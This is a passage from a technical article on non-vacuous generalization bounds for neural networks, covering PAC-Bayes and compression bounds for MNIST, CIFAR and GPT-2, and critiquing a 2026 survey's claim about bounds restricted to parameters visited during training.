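The grokking experiment has only 3,764 training pairs, so the dimension would have to be below about 29. In the GPT-2 experiment, the difficulty is instead the very large number of weights. Tuci and colleagues report that a large fraction of the model's Hessian eigenvalues lie near zero, and every eigenvalue that is zero or negative adds at least one to the dimension. If only 1% of the 124 million eigenvalues were zero or negative, the dimension term would stay above 100 points until the training set had about 390 million independent examples. WikiText-2 has about two million tokens, which are not independent.

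### Bounds for single networks

PAC-Bayes bounds for single networks became non-vacuous much earlier. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy trained a network with 600 hidden units to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 MNIST images. They adjusted a Gaussian posterior over its weights to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound on the error rate. The bound was 16.1%, and the test error was 3.4%. The guarantee covers a network that draws fresh random weights for each prediction, rather than the network that SGD returned.

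The KL divergence in this experiment was about 5,100 nats, which exceeds the random-set bound's limit of $n/18\approx3{,}060$ nats. With this KL divergence and a set containing only one vector, that bound on the gap would be 65 points. The kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound is much tighter because it has no factor of 3 and is tighter when training error is low. The noisy network's training error was 2.8%, so the kl bound still allows a gap of 13.3 points, while the measured gap was 0.6 points.

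Training the prior on part of the data and computing the bound on the rest can reduce the KL divergence. María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) did this for networks that draw random weights, and obtained error bounds of about 1.5% on MNIST and 16.7% on CIFAR-10. The second part of the data then works much like a held-out set. If the prior is already an accurate network, the bound certifies the result without explaining why training on the first part worked.

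Compression gives a bound without requiring random weights. If a code fixed in advance can describe a trained network in $C$ bits, a prior can give that network a probability of about $2^{-C}$, and the dependence term is about $C\log2$. For a network that takes 10,000 bits, this term is about 6,900 nats, which puts the bound 26 percentage points above the training error for 50,000 examples. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues (2022) trained networks within a random low-dimensional subspace of the weights, rounded the result to a few distinct values and compressed it. The table gives their bounds on the error rate.

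| Dataset | Prior fixed before seeing any data | Prior trained on part of the data | Error rate of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% | 99.9% |

Here the guarantee applies to a single deterministic network, but only to the compressed network. Restricting training to a subspace can also make that network less accurate than an ordinary one.

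### Language models and unmodified networks

Lotfi and colleagues extended the approach to language models in 2024. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on web text, restricting the updates to a compressible form. Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so they mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution to limit it. Their bound was about 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for guessing uniformly from the vocabulary. The bound is therefore non-vacuous, but a model with a loss that high would be of little use.

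Marc Finzi and colleagues (2025) treat tokens rather than whole documents as the data points. Successive tokens are not independent, so their proof uses a concentration inequality for martingales, sequences in which each change between successive terms has mean zero given the past. The bound applies to a quantised version of the trained model, with each weight rounded to a few bits. It covers the expected loss on freshly drawn next tokens in contexts that occur in the training text, but does not directly cover new documents.

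Models trained with the compute-optimal ratio of data to weights see about 20 tokens per weight. At 2 bits per weight, describing the weights takes about 0.07 nats per training token, whatever the size of the model. Larger models still get better bounds, because their losses vary less from token to token and rounding their weights raises the loss less.

Khoat Than and Dat Phan (2025) report non-vacuous error bounds for ImageNet-pretrained networks distributed with PyTorch, computed from the training set without compressing the weights or adding noise. A formula that is valid for every learner and uses only the training losses cannot give such a bound, as the example of the memorising learner showed. Their bounds must therefore also use some other property of the model or an assumption about how the model depends on the data.

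### Does restricting to the visited parameters help?

Leroux and colleagues write in the abstract of their May 2026 survey that recent work has recovered non-vacuous guarantees by considering only the parameters reached during training. They do not evaluate any of the bounds numerically, so the claim depends on the papers they cover.

The fine-tuning experiment provides the strongest support. Six of its eight published estimates are below 100 points, and all eight are below 100 when the correct block size is used. But the estimates bound only an average over training sets and seeds, use an optimistic value of $\beta$, and cover only 500 small steps from a trained network. For Langevin dynamics, one can prove a small bound without estimating anything, but in a large network this requires so much noise that it overwhelms training. For ordinary training from scratch with SGD or Adam, none of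 the surveyed papers gives a non-vacuous bound with every term evaluated.

The survey also overstates what the restriction achieves by itself. A run that memorises random labels visits no more parameter vectors than a run that learns. In the fine-tuning experiment, the bound depends as much on the small value of $\beta$ as on the small number of iterates. If $\beta$ were 0.01, the bound would be above 100 points for the same 500 networks.

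Bounds for single networks can cover every checkpoint in a training run without becoming looser, if the networks are noisy or compressed. The averaged PAC-Bayes bound holds for all posteriors at once, so one can place a Gaussian around every checkpoint after training, and with probability at least $1-\zeta$ the bound holds for all of them together, without a $\log T$ term. A compression bound with a fixed code likewise covers every compressed checkpoint. The bound for the worst checkpoint is the largest of the individual bounds. In the experiment by Dziugaite and Roy, adding noisy versions of 5,000 earlier checkpoints would leave the guarantee at 16.1%, provided that none of them had a larger bound.
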